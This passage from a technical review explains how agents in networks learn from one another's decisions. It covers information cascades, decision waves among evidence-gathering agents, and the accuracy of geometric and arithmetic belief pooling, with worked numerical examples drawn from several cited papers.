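Here f is 0.41 and R is 0.40. If agent 2 could not have been following anyone, f would be zero and the decision would be worth exactly θ. Higher thresholds increase R, because agents take longer to reach them and so have gathered more evidence by the time a neighbour decides.

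The correction is small in this example: if agent 3 didn't know about agent 1, it would be off by only 0.15. In Karamched and colleagues' simulations, with thresholds of +30 and −30, all three agents on the line were right more often than three agents working alone, and they finished sooner. The benefit was greatest when individual observations were weak.

On a longer line, each agent has to average over everything the unseen agents before it might have done. If agent 3 chooses H+ after the same second observation, its choice may reflect evidence from up to three agents, and agent 4 should add 2.26. Further down the line, the amount to add approaches 2.56.

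Karamched and colleagues show that on long lines a decision can be worth far more than the threshold θ. An undecided agent's log-odds are always above −θ, so adding more than 2θ takes them past +θ whatever the agent's own evidence is. In the example, the decision is worth less than 2θ, which is 4, so an agent with enough evidence for H− can still stay undecided, at least at this early stage. But once a decision is worth more than 2θ, the next agent follows automatically, and its choice reveals nothing about its own evidence. The agent after that can infer this, so it gives the copied choice the same weight as the original decision and follows too. Every undecided agent further down the line does the same, as in the information cascades that economists study.

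## Cascades, waves and whether early deciders are right

Agents far down a one-way line may copy the previous agent's choice regardless of their own evidence. Economists usually study such copying in models with a fixed order of moves. In these models, each agent sees every earlier choice and chooses once, when its turn comes, so it cannot wait for more evidence.

### Two matching choices are enough

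Bikhchandani and colleagues use the example of Ann, Bob and Carol, who decide in turn whether to adopt something new. Each has one private signal that is right with probability p, both hypotheses are equally likely at first, and anyone who is indifferent tosses a coin. Suppose p is 2/3, so that each signal shifts the log-odds by ln 2, or about 0.69.

Ann follows her signal, so her choice reveals it. If she adopts and Bob's signal is also favourable, he adopts too. If his signal is unfavourable, it cancels hers and he tosses a coin. Bob therefore adopts with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 if adopting is right, and 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 if it is wrong, so his adoption adds ln(5/4) = 0.22 to the log-odds. If both adopt, Carol has log-odds of 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.92 from their choices, more than her own signal can outweigh. She adopts whatever her signal is, so the next agent learns nothing from her choice.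 That agent is in the same position as Carol and also adopts, as does everyone after.

This is an information cascade. Carol is right to copy, because copying gives her a 71% chance of being correct, compared with 67% if she followed her own signal. But the group stops learning at log-odds of 0.92, no matter how many people join.

If Bob rejects after Ann adopts, their signals cancel, and Carol starts afresh in Ann's position. The agents therefore act in pairs until one pair agrees. A pair agrees on the right choice with probability p(1 + p)/2 and on the wrong one with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, so the probability that the eventual cascade is right is

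p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

For p = 2/3, this is 5/7, or about 71%. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten agents is about 1 in 1,800.

Such a cascade is easy to break. Suppose a million people have adopted, and then a public test, also right two times in three, favours rejecting. The log-odds fall from 0.92 to 0.22, so the next person with an unfavourable signal will reject.

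Better information for one agent can harm the others. If Ann's signal is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, Bob always copies her. His choice then reveals nothing about his own signal, so everyone after him copies her too, and the group is right about 67% of the time instead of 71%. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the most respected judge from starting a cascade. Overconfidence can help later agents. If Bob overrates his own signal and follows it when he should toss a coin, his choice always reveals it, and later agents are right 76% of the time.

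### When a long sequence of agents learns

*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008) studies agents who choose in turn but see only some of the earlier choices. It examines when the probability of choosing correctly tends to one as the sequence grows.

The network must have "expanding observations", meaning that for any fixed number K, the probability that agent n sees nobody who moved after agent K tends to zero as n grows. The condition fails if infinitely many agents have at least some fixed positive chance of seeing only members of one finite group. When that happens, those agents can learn only from a limited number of choices and their own signals, so they keep making mistakes.

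Most plausible networks meet this condition. They meet it even if each agent sees only the agent just before it, or one predecessor picked at random. Everyone can also see the same few celebrities, as long as they see somebody recent too. These celebrities can distort DeGroot averaging, but Bayesian agents know who the celebrities are and adjust the weight they give them.

The other condition concerns the strength of private signals. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how much any one of them can change the log-odds, and unbounded otherwise. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that expanding observations and unbounded signals together guarantee learning.

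A line in which each agent sees only its immediate predecessor shows why. Suppose each signal is a number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if H+ is true and 2(1 − s) if H− is true. An agent that sees only s then assigns H+ a probability of exactly s, which can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. If the predecessor is wrong with probability e and chose H+, the agent overrides that choice only when s is below e. Compared with simple copying, this corrects a wrong choice with probability e(2e − e²) and spoils a right one with probability (1 − e)e². The difference is e², so

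new error rate = e − e²

The first agent is wrong 25% of the time, the second 18.8%, the tenth 6.9% and the hundredth 0.9%. Each agent does better than the one it watches because it copies that agent unless it has a good reason not to. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) calls this argument the "improvement principle" and extends the analysis to any number of states and actions. But learning this way is slow, since pooling a hundred signals would almost never give the wrong answer.

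If the densities are instead 1/2 + s and 3/2 − s, no signal can move an undecided agent's belief above 75% or below 25%. The agents' accuracy rises from 62.5% towards 75% but never exceeds it, because no agent would override a predecessor who is right 75% of the time.

Bounded signals usually prevent learning, but Acemoglu and colleagues found an exception in which agent n sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees everyone before it. About 14 of the first million agents then act on their own signals alone. Such agents keep appearing and adding independent evidence, but they become rare enough that their errors hardly matter. The random selection matters because if every agent in a prime-numbered position acted alone, those agents would continue to make errors at the same rate forever.

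### More links or fewer

Even in a small group, it isn't obvious whether agents should see one another's choices. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compares networks by how well the last agent does. In its three-agent examples, agent 3 sees both earlier choices, and the question is whether agent 2 should see agent 1's.

If every signal is right 90% of the time, agent 3 is more accurate when agent 2 does not see agent 1's choice. Agent 3 then has three independent signals and is right 97.2% of the time. If agent 2 does see agent 1's choice, and indifferent agents choose H−, agent 2 copies any choice of H− regardless of its own signal. Agent 3 then cannot infer that signal from agent 2's choice, and its accuracy falls to 93.6%.

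In the second example, an unfavourable signal occurs 10% of the time under H+ and 40% under H−, and a mildly favourable one occurs 80% of the time under H+ and 60% under H−. A third signal, which proves H+, occurs the remaining 10% of the time under H+. With the link, if agent 2 sees agent 1 choose H− and still chooses H+, agent 3 can tell that agent 2 has proof. Without the link, agent 3 can't distinguish proof from a mildly favourable signal. The link raises agent 3's accuracy only from 76.6% to about 77%. Noguchi and colleagues find that dense networks generally do better when very strong signals are common and ordinary ones are unreliable.

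### Followers and holdouts

Agents that can wait for more evidence may stay undecided instead of following another agent's choice. Karamched and colleagues show how this can correct a wrong start in a group where all agents observe one another. All the agents have thresholds of +θ and −θ and gather evidence of equal quality.

Before the first decision, the agents learn nothing from each other's silence, because the thresholds are symmetric. When agent 1 chooses H+, all the others add θ to their log-odds. Anyone whose private evidence was neutral or favoured H+ reaches the threshold and immediately chooses H+ too, while the rest remain undecided.

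The holdouts can now learn from who followed. Let R be the log-likelihood ratio of the fact that an undecided agent's private evidence favoured H+. Each follower adds R to a holdout's log-odds, and by symmetry each of the other holdouts subtracts R. If there are a followers and u holdouts, each holdout's log-odds change by

(a − (u − 1)) × R

Suppose there are 20 agents, θ is 1 and R is 0.3. After agent 1 chooses H+, the holdouts have log-odds between 0 and 1. What they do next depends on the count:

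| Followers | Holdouts | Change in a holdout's log-odds | Next wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | +1.8 | All holdouts choose H+ |
| 10 | 9 | +0.6 | Holdouts with private log-odds above −0.6 choose H+ |
| 8 | 11 | −0.6 | Nobody decides |
| 7 | 12 | −1.2 | Holdouts with private log-odds below −0.8 choose H− |
| 5 | 14 | −2.4 | All holdouts choose H− |

In the last row, 14 agents reject agent 1's choice because so few others accepted it. In the second and fourth rows, any agents still undecided learn more from the new decisions, and further waves may follow.

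The count tends to favour the truth because most agents' private evidence does. In Karamched and colleagues' later paper, on mixed thresholds, approximations for large groups show how strong the effect becomes. With N agents, the first decision comes after a time of about θ²/(4 ln N), when the others have hardly begun to gather evidence. The share that follows is roughly

½ × (1 ± θ/√(4π ln N))

with a plus if the first decision was right and a minus if it was wrong. For 15,000 agents and a threshold of 1, this is 54.5% or 45.5%. Each follower or holdout is worth only about 0.18, but the difference between the two groups is over 1,300 agents, so the holdouts' log-odds move towards the truth by almost 250. They all choose correctly, whichever way the first agent went. But decisions are final, so if the first agent was wrong, the 45.5% who followed it remain wrong.

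### Three agents, step by step

Bate and colleagues simulate groups of up to a few hundred such agents. They introduce the model with three agents, Blue, Green and Pink, whose thresholds are +1 and −1. Blue reaches +1 after 0.303 units of time.

| Log-odds | Blue | Green | Pink |
|---|---|---|---|
| From private evidence | 1.00, chooses H+ | 0.016 | −0.135 |
| After Blue's choice | | 1.016, chooses H+ | 0.865 |
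| After Green's choice | | | 1.226, chooses H+ |

Blue's choice is worth 1, which is enough to take Green past the threshold but not Pink. Pink then sees Green follow and infers that Green's private evidence was positive. At this point, about 59% of undecided agents have positive private evidence if H+ is true, compared with 41% if H− is true. Green's choice is worth ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.361 using the unrounded percentages, which takes Pink past the threshold.

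Green's choice is much weaker evidence than Blue's, although both chose H+. Pink knows that Blue gathered a full unit of evidence, but knows only that Green had some evidence in the same direction. An observer who counted each choice as one unit would treat Green's copying as independent evidence.

If Pink's private log-odds had been below −0.361, Pink would have stayed undecided and gone back to gathering evidence. If both Green and Pink had stayed undecided, each would have subtracted 0.361 to account for the other's indecision, and neither could have decided yet. Each would then know that the other's private evidence had favoured H−. That breaks the symmetry, so further indecision would become informative even though the thresholds are still symmetric.

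### Why larger groups are not always better for their members

Bate and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for most group sizes. Agents in groups of 15 are right 80% of the time, compared with 73% for a lone agent. In groups of 100, the average decision time is about 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a lone agent. The majority's choice keeps getting more accurate as groups grow.

Individual accuracy, however, peaks at some finite group size. In an infinitely large group, everyone is right if the first agent is right, and half are right if it is wrong, so average accuracy is 0.731 + 0.269/2, or 86.6%. In a large but finite group, slightly more than half of the agents resist a wrong first decision, because they have already gathered a little evidence of their own. Average accuracy is therefore above 86.6%, and in the simulations it passed this level at about 200 agents. As the group grows further,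 the first decision comes sooner, and the other agents have less evidence to help them resist it if it is wrong.

Under Karamched and colleagues' approximation, average accuracy declines very gradually, from about 88.0% in a group of a thousand to 87.6% in a group of a million. After a certain point, adding members therefore does almost no harm but no longer improves accuracy.

### The agents left undecided

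The waves often leave some agents undecided. This happened in 45% of Bate and colleagues' simulations of groups of three. In larger groups, the undecided agents typically make up just over half of the group. The third row of the table shows an example with 20 agents, where this slim majority weakens the first agent's evidence without overturning it.

Leftover agents go back to gathering private evidence, but the next one to decide is less accurate than the first agent was. Its accuracy falls from 73% in the smallest groups to about 65% in larger ones. A single leftover agent would still be right 73% of the time. When there are several, they have all received the same social evidence and held out for the same reason, so their log-odds tend to lie on the same side. The next to decide is likely to be one already near a threshold, which it reaches with little new evidence. Bate and colleagues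 suggest that observers should allow for this, although the agents in their simulations don't.

### Hasty and deliberate agents

So far all the agents have had the same threshold. In a later paper, Karamched and colleagues let thresholds differ, so some agents need less evidence than others to decide. The first decision then usually comes from one of these hasty agents, so it is quick but unreliable.

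Suppose 10% of the 15,000 agents are hasty, with a threshold of 0.5, and the rest are deliberate, with a threshold of 1. The first decision comes about three times sooner than if everyone had a threshold of 1, and is right only 62% of the time. If everyone knows everyone else's threshold, the first decision shifts the others' log-odds by 0.5 towards the option chosen. Almost none of the deliberate agents are close enough to their thresholds this early to follow. If the first decision is wrong, about 710 hasty agents follow it and 790 hold out, by the same approximations. Each of these responses shifts everyone else's log-odds by about 0.1, so the 80 extra holdouts shift them towards the truth by about 8. The deliberate agents and the hasty holdouts then choose correctly.

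A wrong first decision therefore misleads about 5% of the mixed group, compared with 45% of a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. On these average figures, the mixed group is right about 98% of the time and the uniform group 88%, even though the mixed group's first decision is wrong more often. But the margin of about 80 holdouts has a standard deviation of about 39, so in some runs it will be too small to be decisive. This happens more often when there are fewer hasty agents, but when there are more, a wrong first decision misleads a larger share of the group. Karamched and colleagues find that an intermediate number works best.

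The benefit depends on agents knowing who is hasty. If all agents assume that others share their own threshold, deliberate agents give a hasty choice a weight of 1 instead of 0.5, and about half of the whole group follows it. Average accuracy is then only about 82%.

### When a quick decision signals skill

Early decisions may also come from the best-informed agents. Reina and colleagues argue that this is common when agents differ in how well they gather evidence and decide at different times. In their model, each agent accumulates noisy evidence, starting from zero, and decides when the total reaches z or −z. An agent's skill is its drift, A, the average rate at which its evidence moves towards the truth. Agents know the distribution of skill in the group but not any individual's skill, including their own.

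A neighbour that reaches z at time t could have any level of skill, so an observer averages over all of them. With even prior odds, it adds

k = ln( ∫ P(z, t | A) p(A) dA / ∫ P(z, t | −A) p(A) dA )

Here p(A) is the frequency of each level of skill, and P(z, t | A) is the probability density of reaching z first, at time t, with drift A. The drift is positive if H+ is true and negative if H− is true. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, the formula simplifies to

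k = ln( average of e^(Az − A²t/2) / average of e^(−Az − A²t/2) )

If everyone has the same skill, the terms containing t cancel and k is 2Az, however long the agent took to decide. If skill varies, the factor e^(−A²t/2) shrinks fastest for the most skilled agents, so a late decision probably comes from an unskilled one. Slow decisions therefore deserved less confidence than quick ones in Marshall and colleagues' model.

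Reina and colleagues simulated 50 agents with about ten neighbours each, and ran each setting 500 times. They counted a cascade whenever one decision triggered at least five others. When skill varied most, the most skilled tenth of agents triggered 163 cascades and the least skilled tenth triggered 17. When skill varied least, they triggered 102 and 77. The most skilled agents' cascades also tended to be larger. The agents ignored silence and treated every neighbour as if it had decided on private evidence alone, yet the large majority usually chose correctly, and did so more often than agents without social information.

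Reina and colleagues conclude that cascades need not be harmful, because early decisions tend to be right and so most cascades spread correct decisions. They also criticise Karamched and colleagues for leaving decision times out of the calculation. This criticism applies to groups whose members differ in skill and don't know how skilled each member is, but the agents in Karamched and colleagues' model all gather evidence of the same known quality.

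Even when the best-informed agent decides first, copying it can waste the other agents' evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 1997 model by Zhang in which agents choose when to act and waiting is costly. Agents with more precise signals gain less from watching others, so they wait less, and the length of an agent's delay reveals its precision. Once the best-informed agent acts, everyone else copies it immediately. If that agent is right 90% of the time and nine others have signals that are right 80% of the time, the group is right 90% of the time, whereas a majority vote of those nine would be right 98% of the time.

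### When a quick decision signals bias

Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not*. Their agents gather evidence independently, without seeing one another's choices, and begin with different leanings, so some start closer to a decision threshold than others. In a large group, the first agent to decide is almost always one of those with the strongest initial leaning, and it chooses the hypothesis it already favoured, whether or not it is true.

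In one simulation, 10,000 agents had log-odds thresholds of +1 and −1. About half started at 0 and half at −0.5. H+ was true, but the first agent to decide chose H−, after about 0.01 units of time. In that time, the evidence moves an agent's log-odds towards the truth by only 0.01 on average, while noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. An agent that starts at −0.5 needs noise of about 3.5 standard deviations to reach −1, which will happen to a few agents among thousands. One that starts at 0 needs about seven, which will happen to almost none. The quality of the evidence therefore barely affects the first decision, because agents have received so little evidence by then.

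The last agents decide as if they had started without any leaning, because by then they have gathered so much evidence, for and against, that their starting point no longer affects the outcome. In this example, the last agent would be right 73% of the time.

Linn and colleagues' result is exact only as the group becomes infinitely large. But in groups of about 100, the most biased agents almost always decide first when the leanings are well separated and the evidence isn't too strong.

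### What separates the two results

The crucial difference is that Reina and colleagues' agents all start at zero, while Linn and colleagues say that their own result doesn't apply to groups without initial leanings. When everyone starts at zero, more skilled agents are more likely to decide first, but the advantage can be modest. Suppose half of a very large group has a drift of 0.5 and half has a drift of 0.1, with a threshold of 2. The first agent to decide is one of the more skilled ones only about 60% of the time. The first decision is right 77% of the time, compared with 74% for the average agent. If some agents started halfway to a threshold, their head start would easily outweigh the advantage of skill.

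The source of the leanings also matters. In Linn and colleagues' example, the leanings are unrelated to the truth. Suppose instead that each agent starts with an independent hint worth 0.5, which it weighs correctly. Correct hints are then e^0.5 times as common as wrong ones, and an agent with a correct hint is e^0.5 times as likely to cover the remaining distance quickly. The odds that the first decision is right are therefore e to 1, a probability of 73%, which is the normal accuracy for a threshold of 1. The agents with hints still decide first, but their decisions are as reliable as anyone else's. If everyone in a large group shares one leaning, however, the first choice will match it whichever hypothesis is true, so an observer learns almost nothing from that choice. Bate and colleagues' leftover agents have a milder version of this problem.

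The time of a decision adds nothing if the observer knows the neighbour's skill, threshold and starting point, and the neighbour has seen nobody else. It carries extra information when the observer is unsure about one of these, and what it suggests depends on which one varies:

| What varies, unknown to the observer | Who tends to decide first | Value of an early decision compared with a late one |
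|---|---|---|
| Quality of evidence | The best informed | Higher |
| Threshold | The hasty | Lower |
| Noise in weighing evidence | The noisiest | Lower |
| Leaning not based on evidence | The most biased | Lower |

In real groups, several of these probably vary at once, so an observer can't know from theory alone whether to give a quick decision more weight or less. Reina and colleagues cite an experiment in which the first fish to decide was generally no less accurate than those that followed. That fits their model better than one in which bias dominates. But they accept that in some species the order of decisions may depend on boldness or impulsiveness instead.

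## When evidence keeps arriving: pooling beliefs round after round

In many groups, agents keep receiving evidence, unlike an agent that stops gathering it at a decision threshold and has nothing more to report. Sensors tracking a ship get new readings, and investors following a company hear more news, so each report mixes old evidence with new. An exact Bayesian would have to separate the two every time. Engineers and economists usually study a simpler scheme called non-Bayesian social learning, in which agents apply Bayes' rule to their own signals and average the beliefs others report.

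### Update, then pool

In each round, every agent receives a new private signal and uses it to update its belief by Bayes' rule. It then averages its belief with its neighbours' beliefs, using fixed weights Tᵢⱼ as in DeGroot's rule.

Ali Jadbabaie and three co-authors introduced an arithmetic version in 2012, which averages probabilities. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Imperfect Private Signal Structure*, restate it. If pᵢ(t) is agent i's probability for H+, then

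pᵢ(t+1) = Tᵢᵢ × pᵢ(t) × P(signal if H+)/P(signal) + the sum of Tᵢⱼpⱼ(t) over i's neighbours

Here P(signal) is the probability agent i assigned to its new signal before seeing it. The first term is therefore the agent's own Bayesian update, multiplied by the weight it gives itself. The neighbours' beliefs are those from the previous round.

The geometric version averages log-odds. If λⱼ(t+1) is the log-likelihood ratio of agent j's new signal, then

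yᵢ(t+1) = the sum of Tᵢⱼ × (yⱼ(t) + λⱼ(t+1)) over agent i and its neighbours

Suppose the three agents on the line start at zero, give equal weight to themselves and everyone they hear, and first receive signals worth 1.0, −1.5 and 0.8. After pooling, they hold −0.25, 0.10 and −0.35. If their next signals are worth 0.5, 0.7 and −0.2, they update to 0.25, 0.80 and −0.55, then pool again and hold 0.53, 0.17 and 0.13.

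Adding neighbours' log-odds instead would work badly here. On the line, the weight of the first signals would grow about 6,700-fold in ten rounds, so new signals could hardly correct them.

### Why both versions learn the truth

Neither version is Bayesian, and such averaging could leave a group permanently wrong if evidence arrived only once. When evidence keeps arriving, the group can correct its errors much more easily.

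The geometric version is easier to analyse. After enough rounds of pooling, agent j's signal has the same weight in everyone's log-odds, which is agent j's influence weight sⱼ. The signal then keeps that weight. Let αⱼ be the average log-likelihood ratio of agent j's signals in favour of the true hypothesis. It is never negative, and it is positive if the signals carry any information. In the long run, every agent's log-odds in favour of the truth therefore grow in each round by an average of

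learning rate = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + … + sₙαₙ

The random errors also accumulate, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the growth eventually exceeds them. Unequal influence can't reverse the direction of the growth, because every term is positive or zero. This result requires a network in which information can flow from everyone to everyone, and at least one agent with informative signals.

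In the arithmetic version, agents learn the truth for a different reason. On average, a new signal raises a Bayesian's belief in whichever hypothesis is true. An agent at 0.5 whose signal is right two times in three will move to 2/3 with probability 2/3 and to 1/3 with probability 1/3, so its average belief in the truth rises to 0.56. Pooling leaves the influence-weighted mean of the agents' beliefs unchanged, so this mean tends to rise as long as any agent gives weight to an informative signal. Because the mean can't exceed one, it must eventually settle, which can happen only when the agents are certain and new signals no longer move their beliefs. They can't all become certain of the wrong hypothesis, because the mean logarithm of their beliefs in the truth would then have to fall without limit, and it also tends to rise.

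Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, connect the two by proving that arithmetic pooling, like many other rules, is equivalent to averaging log-odds with weights that shift with the agents' beliefs. Suppose one agent gives the wrong hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.0001. With equal weights, a geometric average gives 0.0033 and an arithmetic average gives 0.05. The arithmetic result is equivalent to averaging the log-odds with a weight of only 11% on the more confident agent. Arithmetic pooling still moves towards the truth, but less confident agents slow it down.

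### Undoing unequal influence

Suppose signals are normally distributed and agent 2 on the line is the best informed, with α = 0.4, while the other two agents each have α = 0.1. If everyone weights what they hear equally, the influence weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the learning rate is (2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1)/7 = 0.229. The pooled posterior's log-odds grow by 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6 per round. Averaging is slower because it takes a weighted average of the agents' evidence instead of adding it up. It also gives too much weight to agent 2's signals.

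A "doubly non-Bayesian" variant from 2023 corrects both problems. Before pooling, each agent raises the likelihood of its new signal to a power, which multiplies the signal's log-likelihood ratio by the same number. The right power for agent j is 1/sⱼ. On the line, agents 1 and 3 multiply by 3.5 and agent 2 by 2.33. If agent 1 receives a signal with a log-likelihood ratio of 1.0, it enters the pool as 3.5. After the first pooling, it adds 1.75 to agent 1's log-odds, 1.17 to agent 2's and nothing to agent 3's. After the second, these contributions are 1.46, 0.97 and 0.58, and with further rounds all three converge to 1.0.

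Each agent must know its own influence weight, which depends on the whole network. If the pooling weights are balanced, every agent can just multiply by the group size, as with one-off evidence.

### Why the learning rate is a poor measure

Researchers have often compared rules by their learning rates, the speed at which the probability of a wrong hypothesis shrinks. Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning*, call this the rejection rate and show that it isn't a valid measure of performance. An agent can double its rate by squaring its beliefs and rescaling them. This doubles its log-odds without changing their sign, so every decision stays the same.

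What matters for decisions is the error probability, the chance that an agent favours the wrong hypothesis after a given number of rounds. With normal signals and an even prior, an agent's log-odds after t rounds are roughly normal with mean t × (the sum of sⱼαⱼ) and variance 2t × (the sum of sⱼ²αⱼ). The table applies this to the line, assuming that every signal has its long-run weight from the start:

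| Belief | Learning rate | Chance of error after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's evidence alone | 0.400 | 0.234% |
| Geometric, equal listening weights | 0.229 | 0.032% |
| Geometric, balanced weights | 0.200 | 0.027% |
| Pooled posterior | 0.600 | 0.027% |
| Pooled posterior, squared | 1.200 | 0.027% |

Among the three averaging rules, the one with the highest learning rate makes the most errors. It gives agent 2 all the influence and discards everyone else's evidence. Even the exact posterior has a lower learning rate than its own square. Scala and colleagues add that agents who reduce every observation to a single bit could achieve a higher rate than a central observer with the full data, just by raising their beliefs to a large enough power.

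A rule with a higher learning rate eventually produces a stronger belief in the truth in almost every run, but the round after which its belief stays stronger is random. In one simulated run, this took about 25 rounds. In another, it took about 130, and before then the exaggerated belief often favored the wrong answer.

The choice of measure has affected which rule researchers recommend. Earlier work favoured a "min-belief" rule because of its high learning rate. Under this rule, an agent adopts the lowest probability that it or any neighbour gives to each hypothesis. Scala and colleagues simulated a problem with three hypotheses and found that the rule made more errors than geometric pooling in essentially every round. Errors also fell much more slowly under arithmetic pooling than under geometric pooling. In a star network where only the hub had informative signals, the leaves could have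 matched the hub by copying its evidence. They matched it under geometric pooling with suitable weights and starting beliefs, but did worse than the hub under the min-belief rule.

### The permanent gap

With balanced weights, or with the powers 1/sⱼ, errors under geometric pooling decline at the same exponential rate as errors under the pooled posterior. The agents still don't become as accurate as a central observer, because two error probabilities can fall at the same exponential rate while one stays, say, 50% higher than the other.

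The case of a central observer with normal signals shows where the gap comes from. If the observer's total information is A, the sum of the α's of all observations so far, then the log-odds have mean A and variance 2A. The chance that they have the wrong sign therefore falls like e^(−A²/(4A)), or e^(−A/4). Each observation divides the error probability by about e^(α/4), so an agent that is always one observation behind makes about e^(α/4) times as many errors.

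Giving an observation the wrong weight also costs accuracy. If an agent gives it weight w instead of 1, the error probability rises by a factor of e^((w−1)²α/4). Counting a signal twice is thus exactly as harmful as missing it. Under repeated pooling the old signals have the right weights, but there are always recent ones that don't. Adding up these costs gives agent k's network error:

εₖ = ¼ × the sum of (wₖⱼ(τ) − 1)² × αⱼ over all agents j and all ages τ

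Here wₖⱼ(τ) is the weight that agent k gives to agent j's signal after τ rounds of pooling, divided by that signal's long-run weight.

On the line with balanced weights, agent 2 gives every signal the right weight of 1 immediately, so its network error is zero. Agent 1 first gives its own latest signal a weight of 2 and agent 3's a weight of 0. These weights become 1.67 and 0.33 a round later, then 1.44 and 0.56. Their squared deviations from 1 add up to 3.6 over all rounds. If the two hypotheses put the mean of each measurement one standard deviation apart, α is 0.5 for everyone and ε₁ is 3.6 × 0.5/4 = 0.45. Agents 1 and 3 will then always make e^0.45 = 1.57 times as many errors as the central observer.

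Scala and colleagues prove the formula for two hypotheses and normal signals, and add a second factor for the prior. In the long run,

agent k's error probability / central observer's error probability = e^εₖ × cosh((b − b′)/2)

Here b is the correct prior log-odds, and b′ is the prior log-odds that the agents in effect use. cosh(x) is the average of e^x and e^(−x), which equals one when x is zero and is larger otherwise, so any mistake about the prior permanently increases errors. Late errors occur only in the rare runs where the evidence is almost evenly balanced and even a small initial leaning can decide the outcome.

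For ordinary geometric pooling with balanced weights, b′ is the sum of all the agents' initial log-odds. Pooling divides the evidence by the number of agents but does not divide a shared prior, so the prior counts once per agent. The doubly non-Bayesian variant avoids this because its b′ is the influence-weighted average of the initial log-odds.

In Scala and colleagues' main example, ten agents each receive measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0 or 0.1. With an even prior, the network error was 0.038 for a central agent and 0.382 for a peripheral one, so the two agents made 1.04 and 1.47 times as many errors as the central observer.

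One hypothesis was then given a prior probability of 0.65, or log-odds of 0.62. When all ten agents correctly started from 0.65, ordinary geometric pooling counted the prior ten times, and the second factor was cosh(9 × 0.62/2), or about 8.1. If the agents had ignored the prior and started from 0.5, the factor would have been 1.05. Starting from 0.515, which has a tenth of the correct log-odds, would have reduced it to 1.

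Removing links doesn't hurt every agent. When Scala and colleagues deleted one link in this network and made several others one-way, the central agent's network error rose from 0.038 to 0.117, but the peripheral agent's fell from 0.382 to 0.309. These figures are for the doubly non-Bayesian variant, since the weights were no longer balanced. Changing the weights on the same links had a larger effect. When every neighbour got the same small weight, the central agent's error was 0.254 and the peripheral agent's was 0.934.

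### What no local method can avoid

Averaging causes part of the gap, and a better method could remove that part. Distance causes the rest, which remains even if agents make the best possible use of the data that reaches them. Carpentiero and colleagues also calculate how much of the gap is due to distance.

Let dⱼₖ be the number of agent j's latest observations that haven't yet reached agent k. This is zero for neighbours and one less than the number of steps for everyone else. With two hypotheses and equally informative normal signals, agent k's error probability exceeds the central observer's by a factor of at least

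e^(α/4 × the sum of dⱼₖ over all agents j)

On the line with α = 0.5, each end agent lacks one observation, so the factor is e^0.125 = 1.13. Geometric pooling gives a factor of 1.57, so agents could avoid most of its excess errors, but only by keeping a separate record for each source. Carpentiero and colleagues leave open how much accuracy agents could gain from limited extra memory and communication.

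The loss also amounts to a delay. Agent k's error probability follows the central observer's, but lags by the average of dⱼₖ over all agents. Waiting doesn't close the gap, because the central observer keeps learning too. In a one-way ring, where each agent hears only the one before it, the delay grows in proportion to the size of the group. In random networks with just enough links to stay connected, it grows roughly with the logarithm:

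| Agents | Delay in a one-way ring | Approximate delay in a random network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.5 rounds | 1.8 rounds |
| 1,000 | 498.5 rounds | 2.6 rounds |

Even a modest delay can lead to many more errors. In a ring of 25 agents with α = 0.05, the delay is 11 rounds, and each agent makes about 31 times as many errors as the central observer.

If agents are unequally informed, the distances to the best-informed agents matter most. Carpentiero and colleagues simulated 50 agents choosing among three hypotheses. All of them could distinguish the first hypothesis from the other two, but only five could tell the second from the third. In a comparison of two networks, one of the less informed agents made more errors, relative to a central observer, when these five experts were far away than when they were its immediate neighbours. Only the experts' data help to tell the second hypothesis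 from the third, so only the distances to them matter for that distinction.

### Choosing the weights

So far the state of the world has stayed fixed. If it can change, old evidence becomes a burden, because an agent with log-odds of 50 needs a great deal of new evidence to change its mind. Hu, Bordignon and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Aggregation Strategies for Social Learning over Graphs*, study a version of geometric pooling in which each agent first replaces its log-odds y with

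(1 − δ)y + δλ

where λ is the log-likelihood ratio of its new signal. Each signal's weight then shrinks by a fraction δ per round. With δ = 0.01, it halves about every 69 rounds. The agents can follow a changing state, but their error probability no longer falls to zero. When δ is small, it settles at roughly e^(−Φ/δ), where Φ depends on the influence weights.

Hu and colleagues look for the influence weights that maximize Φ. If all agents know the correct probabilities of their signals under each hypothesis, equal influence is optimal, even if some agents' signals are far more informative than others'. This is because a log-likelihood ratio, unlike an estimate of a number, already reflects how informative the signal is.

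In their simulations, ten agents chose among three hypotheses. Five sets of unbalanced weights gave values of Φ between 0.033 and 0.039, and five sets of balanced weights all gave 0.045. With δ = 0.01, the lowest value implies about three times as many errors as the highest.

Equal influence is no longer best when agents misjudge their signals. Suppose an agent's measurements contain extra noise it doesn't know about, whose variance is ε times what it assumes for its measurements. Its log-likelihood ratios are then too large by a factor of 1 + ε. The best influence weight is proportional to 1/(1 + ε), which cancels the exaggeration. An agent whose measurements have twice the variance it assumes should therefore have half the influence of one that assumes the right variance. An agent whose model fits the wrong hypothesis better than the right one should have as little influence as possible.

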